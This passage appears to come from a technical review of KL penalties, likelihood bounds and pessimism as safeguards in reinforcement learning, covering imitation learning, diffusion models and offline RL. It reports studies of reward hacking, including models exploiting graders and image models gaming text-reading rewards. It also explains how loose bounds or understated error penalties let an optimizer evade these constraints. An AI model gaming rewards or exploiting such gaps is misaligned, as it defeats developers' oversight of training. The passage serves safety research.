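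The experiment measured the policy's KL to Mixtral, not to the source of the text Mixtral learned from. Cohen and colleagues infer that the KL to this source was above 10 nats even when the KL to Mixtral was at most 10. If a policy always produces a certain kind of conversation, and the source produces it with probability q, the KL between them is at least log(1/q). Since e^10 is about 22,000, a policy that always keeps the teacher silent would be more than 10 nats from the source if fewer than one in 22,000 real conversations had a silent teacher. Cohen and colleagues consider even that rate implausibly high for conversations in which a teacher repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you."

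The inference is reasonable for a teacher that is always silent, but nobody counted silent conversations in the source, and the 10-nat teacher was silent only part of the time. If half its episodes became silent, the inference would hold only if the source produced silent conversations less than about once in 2 billion. Text from the web may contain blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so Mixtral's prediction of one empty message after another could be accurate. Mixtral would then be a good model of a source that is itself a poor model of a trusted teacher. A direct test could use a second language model as the trusted policy, train an imitator on its text, and measure the KL to both.

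### An imitator that uses the lowest probability

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over programs with a minimum, using the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator ranks the programs by weight and keeps a program if its weight is at least a fraction α of the total weight of that program and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any remaining program gives it. If three programs give a harmful action probabilities of 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it zero. If they give an ordinary action 70%, 80% and 90%, the imitator gives it 70%. These minimums add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the imitator asks a human to choose the action.

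As long as the program that describes the true human is kept, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the human does. KL(policy ‖ imitator) is then at least as large as KL(policy ‖ human), so any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the human. The estimation gap is therefore never positive, so the penalty may be too strict but never too lenient. If α is smaller than δ times the true program's initial weight, that program is kept forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning also deliberately lowers uncertain estimates, but of values instead of probabilities.

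A reference model that is too certain about which action to take can make the KL penalty too strict. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) examined this problem in learned references. If the reference is a normal distribution with a variance of 0.01, a policy with the same variance whose average action differs from the reference's by 0.1 has a KL of 0.5 nats. If both variances are 0.001, the KL is 5 nats. In the experiments, KL and its gradients grew very large as the reference's variance shrank, and training became unstable even though the reference's average actions were reasonably good. The pessimistic imitator could also leave no policy with a small KL, which is why Cohen and colleagues let the agent decline to act and ask for help.

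In a small simulation, the imitator rarely asked for help while recommending restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It used about half a million candidate models of the human agent. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. But one of the candidates matched the human exactly, which would rarely be the case in practice.

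The general guarantee is much weaker. The sum of the cubed request probabilities over infinite time is finite, so requests must become rare, but the upper bound on that sum can be very large. With two actions, an initial weight of one in 1,000 for the true program, and α = 10^(−5), the bound is about 5 × 10^19.

Commenters on the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* discussed whether a better guarantee is possible. One described a case in which each wrong program fails at a different time. The number of requests is then inversely proportional to the true program's initial weight, and that weight could be astronomically small. The post's author replied that most observations would rule out a large share of the wrong programs at once, at least early on. Another commenter sketched a method in which the number of requests depends mainly on the combined weight of harmful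 programs divided by the weight of the true one. Commenters disagreed about whether this ratio would be manageable, and one thought it could well be 2^100 or more.

Nobody has a practical version of the imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test the remedy on a language model. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible programs. However, they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe could occur, because the group might miss an important possibility.

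The remedy also restricts useful behavior that no human would think of. In a forum thread also titled *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one reader objected that the plan stops working once someone wants an AI to do what they could not do themselves. Another argued that people can often recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even if the steps to it look strange. Cohen and colleagues accept that the restriction limits performance, and aim for AI that is somewhat superhuman and not catastrophic.

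### Heavy-tailed reward errors under an exact KL

Even an exact KL to a perfectly trusted reference can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors, as the earlier construction by Kwa and colleagues shows. When outputs with an error above t appear a fraction c/t of the time, the KL is roughly

(c/t) × log [(c/t) / P(error > t)]

where P is the probability under the reference. A heavy tail is one for which log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL falls toward zero as the threshold rises. The table compares a heavy tail, P = t^(−3), with a light one, P = e^(−t), for c = 1.

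| Threshold t | Share of outputs above it | KL with heavy tail | KL with light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

The average reward rises by about 1.5 with the heavy tail and about 1.0 with the light one, at both thresholds. With the heavy tail, the policy therefore gets the same increase with almost no KL divergence.

Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both reward and KL than find such a policy. They are more worried about methods that hold KL at a fixed target. A policy can then raise its reward by making rare errors more extreme while the quality of its other outputs declines. Making these errors more extreme adds little KL. Bounding the reward would prevent the problem, but could create a new one if the true goal has heavy tails. For instance, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason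 to avoid huge losses.

Light tails don't guarantee safety either if the errors depend on usefulness. Suppose usefulness follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward has normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 when usefulness is between −1 and 1, and no errors otherwise. Almost all outputs with an extremely high reward are then ordinary outputs with large errors, and their average usefulness is at most about 1, however high the reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a dependence like this explains why earlier experiments found that too much optimization reduced quality, although the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

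*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with Rényi divergence. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio policy(y)/reference(y), whereas KL is the average log-ratio, so a few huge ratios dominate the Rényi divergence. In the heavy-tailed example above, it rises from 4.6 to 9.2 as the threshold goes from 100 to 10,000, while KL falls almost to zero. The paper proves that limiting Rényi divergence keeps the reward gain finite for many heavy-tailed errors, although the theorem does not cover tails as heavy as t^(−3).

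One experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on a reward made heavy-tailed by raising its magnitude to the 6th, 8th or 10th power. With a KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, but the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the stronger model's score usually rose and leveled off. In another test, the policy's raw token IDs were fed directly into a reward model, which can give high scores to nonsense. The reward developed heavier tails under the KL penalty than under the Rényi penalties, and an outside reward model's score again rose and then fell only with KL. Optimization can therefore bring out extreme rewards that ordinary samples do not reveal. All the runs used β = 1, and Rényi divergence of order 2 or more is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may have come from a stronger penalty.

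A strong enough KL penalty can prevent reward hacking, but it may also prevent useful learning. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader in up to 49.8% of cases. A strong KL penalty toward the initial model reduced this to zero, but accuracy stayed within 3 points of the initial model's. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in simpler environments, even with a known safe policy as the reference. When the best policy was far from the safe one, often no penalty strength blocked the hacking without also blocking the improvement. This was true of both KL and a measure based on squared probability ratios.

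## What happens in diffusion models, where the likelihood cannot be computed?

The KL estimates in the earlier sections use the exact log-probability of a sampled response. Developers cannot compute this for diffusion models, so they approximate it, and the approximation's errors carry over into the KL estimate. The errors also affect the reward part of training, because the usual algorithms raise the log-probability of good outputs and lower that of bad ones.

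### Many paths to the same output

A diffusion language model writes by filling in blanks step by step. At each step, its network predicts every missing token from the prompt and the tokens already in place, and the software keeps some of the predictions. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, who developed the SPG method, a model called LLaDA writes 256 tokens in 128 steps. It works through blocks of 32 tokens and keeps the two predictions to which it assigns the highest probability at each step.

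An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. A diffusion model can fill in the same response in many orders, and its predictions depend on the order. Suppose a two-token response has a probability of 20% if the model fills in the left token first, and 2% if it fills in the right token first. If both orders are equally likely, the probability of the response is the average, 11%. A response of 256 tokens has about 10^507 possible orders, far too many to average over.

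An image diffusion model starts from random noise, and its network removes a little of the noise at each step. Some sampling methods also add a little fresh noise at every step, so many paths can lead to the same image. The image's probability density is then an integral over all these paths.

### Three substitutes for the likelihood

The substitute that needs the least compute is a one-step estimate. The software blanks out the whole response, runs the network once, and multiplies the predicted token probabilities as if the tokens were independent. Suppose a model answers "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half. The one-step estimate gives "yes yes" a probability of 25% instead of 50%, and it also gives 25% to "yes no", which the model never produces.

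The ELBO uses more context. The software blanks out a random part of the finished response and measures the probability the network gives to the missing tokens. If the model fills in one token at a time in random order, the ELBO equals the average log-probability over all orders. In the two-token example, this is the average of log 0.20 and log 0.02, or −2.76. The true log-likelihood is log 0.11, or −2.21. The ELBO is never higher than the true log-likelihood, because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The difference, 0.55 here, is the slack of the bound.

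Real decoders do not choose positions at random, so the ELBO may not bound the log-probability of their output. Wang and colleagues partly address this by masking tokens the way LLaDA's decoder does. They pick one block, leave the earlier blocks nearly complete and mask all the later ones. On Countdown puzzles, this raised SPG's average accuracy from 62.8% to 69.9%.

The third substitute adds up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps that the model took. The sum can be exact for that path, but it leaves out other paths to the same output. For text, it also takes a lot of compute, because training has to run the network again for every step. When Wang and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems, each update took 7.5 minutes, compared with 0.6 for SPG, and the resulting model was less accurate.

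### Why the direction of the bound matters

Suppose a bad two-token answer has a log-probability of −8.34 in one order and −11.66 in the other. Its ELBO is −10 and its true log-likelihood is −9.

Raising an ELBO raises the minimum possible value of the true log-likelihood, but lowering it does not guarantee that the true log-likelihood falls. In this example, training could reduce the second log-probability to −21.69 while the first rose slightly to −8.31. The ELBO would fall to −15, but the true log-likelihood would still be −9. The model would produce the bad answer as often as before, almost always in the first order, and the slack would have grown from 1 to 6.

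Wang and colleagues use a similar two-token model to show that the ELBO goes to minus infinity if the network's probability for a token reaches zero in just one context, even if it stays high in another. Halving a small probability lowers the ELBO as much as halving a large one, although halving the small one hardly changes how often the model gives the answer.

In this example, the slack is an estimation gap, and widening it improves the training objective. But the reward provides a check, because if the model keeps giving the bad answer, new batches will contain it and training will penalize its low reward again. The wasted updates slow learning, but the model can't keep both the bad answer and a high reward. A KL penalty has no comparable check, because the estimate is the only measure of drift during training.

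### KL penalties made from bounds

To estimate KL, a developer can replace both log-likelihoods with ELBOs. For an output y, this gives

ELBO(policy) − ELBO(reference) = log [policy(y) / reference(y)] − slack(policy) + slack(reference)

This estimate can be wrong in either direction, depending on which slack is larger. In the example above, if the reference is the model before training, the true log-ratio for the bad answer is zero but the estimate is −5. If the reference had a slack of 6 and the policy a slack of 1, the estimate would be +5.

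Averaged over the policy's outputs, the estimation gap is the policy's slack minus the reference's. The reference is fixed, so its slack for a given output cannot change, but training can increase the policy's slack. If the developer subtracts β times the estimated log-ratio from the reward, with β = 0.1, each extra nat of policy slack raises the penalized reward by 0.1.

Comparing whole denoising paths avoids this problem. The KL between two models' paths splits into two parts:

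KL(paths) = KL(final outputs) + average KL(paths, given the output)

Neither part can be negative, so the path KL never understates the KL between final outputs, but it can overstate it. For example, two models may have the same output distribution, but one reaches each output by two routes with probabilities of 50% and 50%, while the other uses the same routes with probabilities of 90% and 10%. The output KL is then zero, but the path KL is 0.37 or 0.51, depending on the direction, so the penalty discourages a harmless change.

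The path KL has a convenient formula for image models that add fresh noise at every step. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write it as a weighted average of the squared difference between the two networks' predictions in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*. For the standard noisy sampler, the weight at noise level t is (1 − t)/t, where t = 0 is a clean image and t = 1 is pure noise.

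The experiments use a weight of 1 at every noise level, as some earlier methods do, so the penalty is no longer guaranteed to bound the KL. Suppose the squared difference is 1 for noise levels between 0.01 and 0.1 and zero elsewhere. The correct formula gives 2.21 and the simplified one gives 0.09, which is about 25 times too small. If the difference lies between 0.9 and 0.99 instead, the simplified penalty is about 17 times too large. An optimizer could reduce its penalty by making its changes in the last, nearly clean steps, but the experiments do not test whether this happens. They also use a deterministic sampler for most of the training, so even the correct weights would not strictly bound the KL between the distributions of images the sampler produces.

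### SPG's upper bound for bad answers

SPG raises the ELBO for responses that score above their group's average, and lowers an upper bound for those that score below it. For each position in the response, the upper bound raises the network's probability for the correct token to a power of at least 1, averages the results over many patterns of blanks, and only then takes the logarithm. If a token has a probability of 0.5 with one pattern and 0.001 with another, the ELBO is −3.80. The upper bound's formula with a power of 1 gives −1.38, and this value can fall below −1.39 only if the larger probability also falls.

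The proof of the upper bound adds a constant, which Wang and colleagues drop because it does not affect the gradient. Without it, the quantity that training lowers can lie below the true log-likelihood. For example, if the network gives the first of two tokens a probability of 0 without the second and 1 with it, and gives the second a probability of 1 without the first and 0 with it, the response has a true probability of 50%, but the formula without the constant gives 25%. Training still follows the gradient of an upper bound, but for 256 tokens, 128 steps and a power of 1, the constant is more than 300,000 nats, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee much about a real response.

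Sampling adds another error. The formula needs an average over all patterns of blanks, but most of the experiments use only two patterns. The logarithm of an average taken over so few samples tends to be too low. Suppose, ignoring the weights, that a token has a probability of 0.9 under half the patterns and 0.001 under the rest. The correct value is −0.80, but the expected estimate is −1.21 with four samples, −2.15 with two, and −3.51 with one, which is the same as the ELBO. Using few samples therefore moves the estimate of the upper bound toward the lower bound.

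Wang and colleagues tried a looser bound that can be estimated from samples without bias, but with a power of 1, it reduced average accuracy on Countdown from 66.4% to 57.9%. Their final method instead averages the upper bound and the ELBO for bad responses, which also reduces noise in the gradient.

Training LLaDA with SPG on two mathematics tests and two kinds of puzzle improved on the best earlier method for each. The gains were 3.6 percentage points on GSM8K, 2.6 on MATH500, 18.4 on Countdown puzzles and 27.0 on 4×4 Sudoku. The table separates the contribution of the new bound from that of the rest of the algorithm, for responses of up to 256 tokens.

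| Test | Best earlier method | SPG with ELBO for all responses | SPG with mixed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.5% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| MATH500 | 37.4% | 37.6% | 40.0% |
| Countdown | 52.3% | 66.0% | 70.7% |
| Sudoku | 67.0% | 89.4% | 94.0% |

The mixed bound accounts for nearly all of the gain in mathematics, but only about a quarter of it on Countdown and a sixth on Sudoku. Averaged over three response lengths, replacing the ELBO with the mixed bound adds 2.2 and 1.0 points on the two mathematics benchmarks, 2.8 on Countdown and 7.6 on Sudoku. On the shortest MATH500 responses, the ELBO alone did better, scoring 35.8% against 33.4%. The main figures come from the checkpoint with the best test accuracy, which probably makes them somewhat high, but SPG also beat the earlier methods when the researchers chose checkpoints on separate problems.

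Lowering the ELBO of bad answers works much better than ignoring them. Average accuracy on Countdown was 45.5% with no term for bad answers, 67.1% with the ELBO, and 69.9% with the mixed bound. Most of the improvement therefore occurs despite the loophole in the lower bound.

Other tests suggest that a valid bound is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results. With a power of 0.5, the formula is no longer an upper bound even in theory, yet SPG without the ELBO mixture performed about as well as it did with powers of 1 or more on every test except Sudoku. Wang and colleagues also shifted the rewards so that none was negative. The ELBO is then a valid bound, because no term in the objective favors lowering a likelihood, but a simple policy-gradient method reached only 25.4% accuracy on Countdown. The shift also removes the benefit of directly penalizing bad answers.

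On some tasks, sampling error may matter more than the choice of bound. Increasing the number of samples from two to four raised SPG's average accuracy on Countdown from 69.9% to 81.8%, a much larger gain than the 2.8 points from the mixed bound. On MATH500, accuracy fell from 38.4% to 37.6%.

### KL estimators with approximate likelihoods

SPG has no KL penalty, and Wang and colleagues leave open how to add one correctly. ESPO, the method in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025), includes one. It treats the whole response as a single action because the ELBO is a bound only for the whole response, and each token's term in the ELBO is not that token's log-probability.

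In a test on Sudoku, models trained with one-step likelihood estimates hardly learned, whether the estimates were for single tokens or whole responses. Training with the evidence lower bound (ELBO) split into tokens worked at first, but then became unstable and collapsed. Training with the ELBO for the whole response was stable and earned the highest reward.

The whole-response version needs a correction for length. If the ELBO rises by 0.05 nats per token, the estimated probability of a 256-token response increases by a factor of about 360,000. Ou and colleagues divide the total change by the number of tokens before taking the exponential, which gives a ratio of 1.05. This correction keeps training stable, but the result is no longer the true probability ratio, even if the ELBO is exact.

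They then compared k1, k2 and k3 on Sudoku, with ELBOs in place of log-likelihoods:

- **k3** left the reward stuck at a low level. Its KL estimates and gradients had rare but extreme spikes.
- **k1** improved the reward at first, but training became erratic and the reward collapsed to zero. The KL estimate fell well below zero.
- **k2** was stable and earned the highest reward.

The exponential in k3 explains the spikes. If the policy's ELBO is 5 nats below the reference's, k2 is 12.5 and k3 is 142. If it is 10 nats below, k2 is 50 and k3 is about 22,000. Differences of this size are rare for single tokens but can easily occur over a whole response. This helps explain why k3 in the loss was stable in the earlier experiments with ordinary language models, which applied it to each token separately.

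k2 also has a blind spot. If the true log-ratio is 3 and the policy has 3 nats more slack than the reference, the two cancel and k2 is zero. Noise can also make k2 too large. If the researchers scored two identical models with different random blanks, and each ELBO estimate had a standard deviation of 3 nats, k2 would average 9 instead of zero. They avoid this by using the same blanks for both models.

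Ou and colleagues attribute k1's collapse to its zero average gradient, which leaves the policy unconstrained. However, this explanation holds only for exact log-likelihoods. An ELBO is the log-likelihood minus the slack, so if the responses come from the current policy, the average gradient is

average gradient of k1 = 0 − average gradient of the policy's slack

Putting k1 in the loss only adds noise when the likelihoods are exact. When ELBOs replace them, training to lower k1 also pushes the policy, on average, to loosen its own bound.

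This could explain why the KL estimate is negative, which a lack of constraint alone does not explain. If the likelihoods were exact and the responses came from the current policy, the average log-ratio would be the true KL, which cannot be negative. The collapse in reward does not rule out exploitation, because k1 has no lower limit and a sufficiently negative estimate can outweigh the lost reward.

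Two other factors may push k1 below zero. Ou and colleagues' standard setup makes eight updates on each batch, and these updates can make old responses less probable. The decoder may also produce text from a different distribution than the one the ELBO describes.

### Did the slack grow during training?

The main experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Ou and colleagues do not compare the ELBO with an exact likelihood during training, so they cannot show whether the slack grew. The negative k1 estimate is the strongest sign that it did. Wang and colleagues also report weaker evidence from Sudoku, where the reward rose quickly under training with the ELBO alone but leveled off below that of the other versions. They attribute this to the one-sided bound, but a plateau can have many causes.

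Researchers could measure the slack directly for short outputs. If a model fills in a 16-token answer one token at a time in random order, the answer's exact likelihood depends on the network's predictions for about 65,000 patterns of blanks. A researcher could compute this likelihood for a few answers at several checkpoints and see whether the slack grows faster for penalized answers or when the objective includes k1.

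ESPO's results suggest that a growing slack, if it occurs, need not be a serious problem. The method uses the plain ELBO for both good and bad responses, with two samples. It averaged 81.0% on Countdown with LLaDA, close to the 81.8% that SPG reached with four samples. This is only a rough comparison, because the two methods differ in many ways, including how they reduce sampling noise. Taking more samples also increases training time less than proportionally. In one of Ou and colleagues' coding runs, going from one sample to four increased training time by 61%, because generating the responses takes most of the time.

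### Likelihood estimates or loss functions in image models

Choi and colleagues studied whether the loss function, the likelihood estimate or the sampling method matters most when training an image model on a reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium mainly on GenEval, an automated test of whether an image shows the requested objects in the right number, color and position. They compared ELBO estimates with estimates that add up the log-probabilities of the denoising steps, and concluded that the likelihood estimate matters more than the loss function.

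The evidence for this is strongest for speed. Training with an ELBO and a deterministic sampler took about 90 GPU hours to reach a GenEval score of 0.95, while Flow-GRPO, an earlier method that uses the denoising steps, took 423. With the same sampler and the ELBO, training with each of four loss functions ended at a score between 0.94 and 0.96.

However, much of the speedup comes from the sampler. The ELBO needs only the finished image, so it works with a deterministic sampler that takes 10 steps. The estimate based on denoising steps needs a noisy sampler, which took 40 steps in most runs. The ELBO was 4.68 times as fast as Flow-GRPO with the deterministic sampler, but only 1.24 times as fast with a noisy one.

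With the noisy sampler and the simplest loss function, the ELBO had no advantage in final score either, at 0.90 compared with 0.92 for the denoising-step estimate. Changing the loss function while keeping the ELBO and the noisy sampler raised the score to as much as 0.96, so the loss function made a larger difference there than the likelihood estimate did.

The study also does not show that a more accurate likelihood estimate improves training, since Choi and colleagues do not compare any estimate with the exact likelihood. They tested three ways of weighting the noise levels in the ELBO. The weighting from the path-KL derivation, which has the best claim to being a real bound, was the only one that did not train stably. It gives a weight of 99 to a noise level of 0.01 and a weight of 0.01 to a noise level of 0.99, so a few samples can dominate the gradient. The two stable weightings follow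 the derivation less closely but are more even.

These image methods lower the ELBO of bad images, so they have the same one-sided problem as the text methods, but part of the loss function limits it. In the simplest version, each update is scaled by the estimated ratio of the image's new probability to its old one. After the ELBO of a bad image has fallen by 5 nats, this ratio is 0.007, so further updates barely lower the ELBO until the next batch. GRPO's clipping has a similar effect.

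### Does reward hacking come from the likelihood or the reward?

Image models show clear cases of reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained with Flow-GRPO to write requested text in an image, such as a name on a storefront. The reward came from software that reads the text. The score rose, but the images became noisy and unrealistic, with blurred backgrounds.

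He and colleagues blame reward hacking on the reward itself. A text reader ignores everything in the image except the text, and a learned reward model is reliable only for images like those in its training data. To support this, they use the exp(reward/β) formula for the best policy under an exact KL penalty. If two images are equally likely under the reference and the reward wrongly scores the worse one 0.5 higher, then with β = 0.1 the best policy produces the worse one about 150 times as often. So a faulty reward is enough to cause the hacking, even if every likelihood is exact.

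Their remedy, GARDO, also targets errors in the reward by applying the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images whose reward looks least trustworthy. It scores each image's uncertainty by taking the fraction of the batch that the image beats on the training reward and subtracting the average fraction it beats on two other reward models. If an image beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but only 30% and 40% on the other two, its uncertainty score is 0.60. He et al. report that penalizing this small group is enough to prevent reward hacking, and that the model can still pursue higher rewards freely on the remaining images.

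The uncertainty score is also an estimate and could be wrong. An image that all three reward models overrate gets a low uncertainty score and probably avoids the penalty. GARDO also regularly replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the KL penalty does not limit the total drift from the original model.

The success of KL penalties is indirect evidence that the likelihood estimate is not the main cause of reward hacking. According to He and colleagues, an ordinary KL penalty can prevent the worst reward hacking, although it slows learning and keeps the model close to a mediocre reference. If the policy could easily drift from the reference without raising the estimated KL, a stronger penalty would probably not help so much.

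The choice of likelihood estimate can still affect the side effects of training. In Choi and colleagues' comparison using the simplest loss function and a noisy sampler, the reward was the same and the GenEval scores were close, at 0.92 with the denoising-step estimate and 0.90 with the ELBO. The images from the model trained with the ELBO scored higher on a separate model of visual appeal (5.03 compared with 4.55) but slightly lower on ImageReward, a model of human preferences (0.75 compared with 0.83). These mixed results do not show that either estimate causes more reward hacking.

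## Does pessimism protect offline reinforcement learning when the uncertainty is estimated?

When a policy learns only from a fixed dataset, the usual safeguard is pessimism, which lowers the estimated value of actions where data are scarce. Two influential pessimistic methods, CQL and MOPO, date from 2020. Over the next four years, researchers tested the assumptions behind such methods, mostly on simulated robots.

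### Extrapolation error

Many offline methods learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. Later rewards count less, by a discount factor γ for each step, often 0.99. For each recorded step, training moves Q(s, a) toward a target:

reward + γ × Q(next state, the policy's next action)

The dataset contains the action taken in the next state, but the target uses the action the policy would take. If that action is not in the data, its value is only the network's extrapolation from other actions, and no recorded outcome corrects it. The resulting mistake is called extrapolation error.

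Because the policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, these mistakes lead to overestimates, as in the optimizer's curse. Each overestimate enters the target for the preceding action, and the error spreads to earlier actions with no new data to correct it.

The error can also compound, because training a network to raise the value of one action usually raises the values of similar actions. Suppose that raising the value of a recorded action by 1 raises the value of the unrecorded action in its target by 1.05. With a discount factor of 0.99, each round of updates then multiplies the error by 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04, and after 600 rounds an error of 1 exceeds 10 billion.

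Value estimates can be far too high even with a common precaution, which is to train several value networks, called an ensemble, and use the lowest estimate. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) compared estimated values with true ones on three datasets from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The estimates were too high by between 3.7 million and 26 trillion with two networks, and by between about 2,500 and 885,000 with 20.

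### Conservative Q-learning

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method that Kumar and colleagues propose, changes the loss that trains the value function:

loss = α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ½ × average of (Q − target)²

The first part lowers the values of actions that are likely under the policy and raises the values of actions in the data, with a strength set by α. The main practical version replaces the average value under the policy with log Σ exp Q(s, a), a smooth approximation to the highest value in each state. The second part is the ordinary loss.

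If the values are stored in a table instead of a network, each update sets

Q(s, a) = target − α × [policy(a) / data(a) − 1]

where data(a) is the share of recorded actions in state s that are a. Suppose the data contain action A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, the policy chooses each half the time, and α is 1. CQL deducts 4 from B and adds 0.44 to A. The value of A may therefore be too high, but the policy's average value falls by 1.78. This average deduction is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy matches the data.

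Kumar and colleagues use this fact to prove that, in every state in the dataset, the policy's estimated average value is no higher than its true value. They also show that CQL in effect penalizes the policy for departing from the data. The penalty depends on the average of policy(a)/data(a), the same ratio that appears in the Rényi divergence of order 2.

The proof needs several conditions that are hard to meet in practice:

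- **Coverage.** Every action must appear in the data for every recorded state. A robot's motors have a continuous range of settings, so almost all actions are missing from any finite dataset.
- **A large enough α.** The deduction must outweigh the sampling error. That error depends on how many records there are, but the deduction depends only on the shares. If B makes up one of 10 records in one state and 1,000 of 10,000 in another, CQL deducts the same amount in both, although the first state needs an α about 30 times as large.
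- **Slow policy changes.** In the full algorithm, the loss uses an approximation of the policy, so the bound can fail if the policy moves too far between updates.
- **A simple value function.** The basic proof assumes a table. Kumar and colleagues extend it to linear functions and some neural networks, but leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. In a network, lowering one value also changes others.

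In the robot experiments, α came from an automatic procedure rather than the theorem's formula. The lower bound still held on all three Hopper datasets, where CQL's estimates were 43, 11 and 7 below the true values. This is encouraging, but it was measured on one robot and does not follow from the theorem.

Another experiment shows why keeping the policy close to the data may not be enough if the estimated values aren't corrected. Kumar and colleagues tracked the highest estimated value among random actions minus the estimated value of the recorded action. With BEAR, a method that only constrains the policy, this difference was positive on data from an expert, so at least one random action had a higher estimated value than the expert's action. The difference grew during training, and performance eventually deteriorated. With CQL, the difference was generally negative.

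### MOPO's penalty for model error

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, take a different approach. They use the dataset to train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and action, and the policy then learns from simulated experience in this model. Since the model can be wrong, they deduct an uncertainty term from every reward:

penalized reward = reward − λ × u(s, a)

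Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error for that state and action. The theory rests on the assumption that u is at least as large as the true error everywhere. The proof has four steps:

1. The difference between a policy's total reward in the model and in reality is a discounted sum of one-step mistakes along the path that the policy takes in the model. Each mistake is the difference in value between the next state the model predicts and the one that would really follow.
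2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no state is worth more than 100. If the predicted and true distributions of the next state differ by a total variation of d, the mistake is at most 100 × d.
3. Since u is at least d, setting λ to 0.99 × 100 = 99 makes the deduction cover every mistake. The penalized total in the model is then never higher than the true total.
4. The chosen policy has the highest penalized total. Any other policy's penalized total is below its true total by at most 2λ times the uncertainty it accumulates, once for the model's error and once for the deduction. The chosen policy's true total is therefore at least that of any other policy, minus this amount.

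The chosen policy should therefore do about as well as the policy that collected the data, because the model is usually accurate on behavior that is common in the data.

The λ in this example is so strict that a prediction that is wrong 1% of the time is penalized by 0.99, almost the largest possible reward. In their experiments, Yu and colleagues instead trained an ensemble of models, each predicting a next state and a standard deviation. They used the largest predicted standard deviation as u and chose λ between 0.5 and 5 for the standard benchmark tasks. They acknowledge that this u has no theoretical guarantee.

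### How one understated error attracts the policy

The assumption has to hold everywhere because the policy is optimized to maximize the penalized reward. Suppose a delivery robot can take four routes, and the data mostly cover route A. The model's error in the table is in units of reward, so λ = 1 would be enough if u were never too low.

| Route | True reward | Reward in model | Estimated error u | Penalized reward, λ = 1 | Penalized reward, λ = 2 |
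|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| B | 4 | 14 | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| C | 2 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| D | 12 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 9 |

The model is badly wrong about B, but the penalty covers the whole error and the policy avoids B. The model is also wrong about C, by 13, but u is only 3 there. With λ = 1, the policy chooses C and earns 2, although D would have earned 12. Adding a thousand more routes with correct penalties would make u very accurate on average, but the policy would still choose C unless one of those routes had a penalized reward above 12.

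Doubling λ removes C's advantage, but it also makes D look worse than A. The policy then chooses A and earns 10, which is safe but 2 less than it could have earned. A developer who sees only the model's predictions and u cannot tell that the policy should avoid C and choose D.

### How closely do penalties track the true error?

Researchers can measure a model's true error in a simulator, so Yu and colleagues trained some policies with that error as the penalty instead of u. In one task, the data showed a two-legged robot called HalfCheetah running, and the policy had to learn to make it jump. The average total reward was 4,017 with the estimated penalty, 3,819 with the true error and −981 with no penalty. The −981 is very uncertain, because those runs varied enormously and a similar method without a penalty scored 2,971. In an ordinary running task, the averages were 6,406 with the estimated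 penalty, 6,984 with the true error and 6,409 with no penalty, so the estimated penalty made almost no difference.

These results suggest that u was accurate enough for the jumping task. However, the simulated experience in that task came from random actions rather than the policy's. This made it harder for training to steer the policy toward states where the model was wrong and u was too low.

Other results are much worse than the theory suggests. The researchers also tested MOPO on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded data on which a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. On the Hopper dataset that includes expert behavior, MOPO scored 23.7, while simply imitating the data scored 111.9.

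Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured most directly how well penalties track the model's error. They trained policies in the model without a penalty and selected the five whose total reward the model overestimated most. They then replayed these policies' model-generated steps in the real simulator to measure the model's error at each step. The table shows the rank correlation between each penalty and the true error, where 1 means that they put all cases in the same order and 0 means no relationship.

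| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recorded data | HalfCheetah, exploitative policies | Hopper, other recorded data | Hopper, exploitative policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO's largest predicted standard deviation | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the models' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

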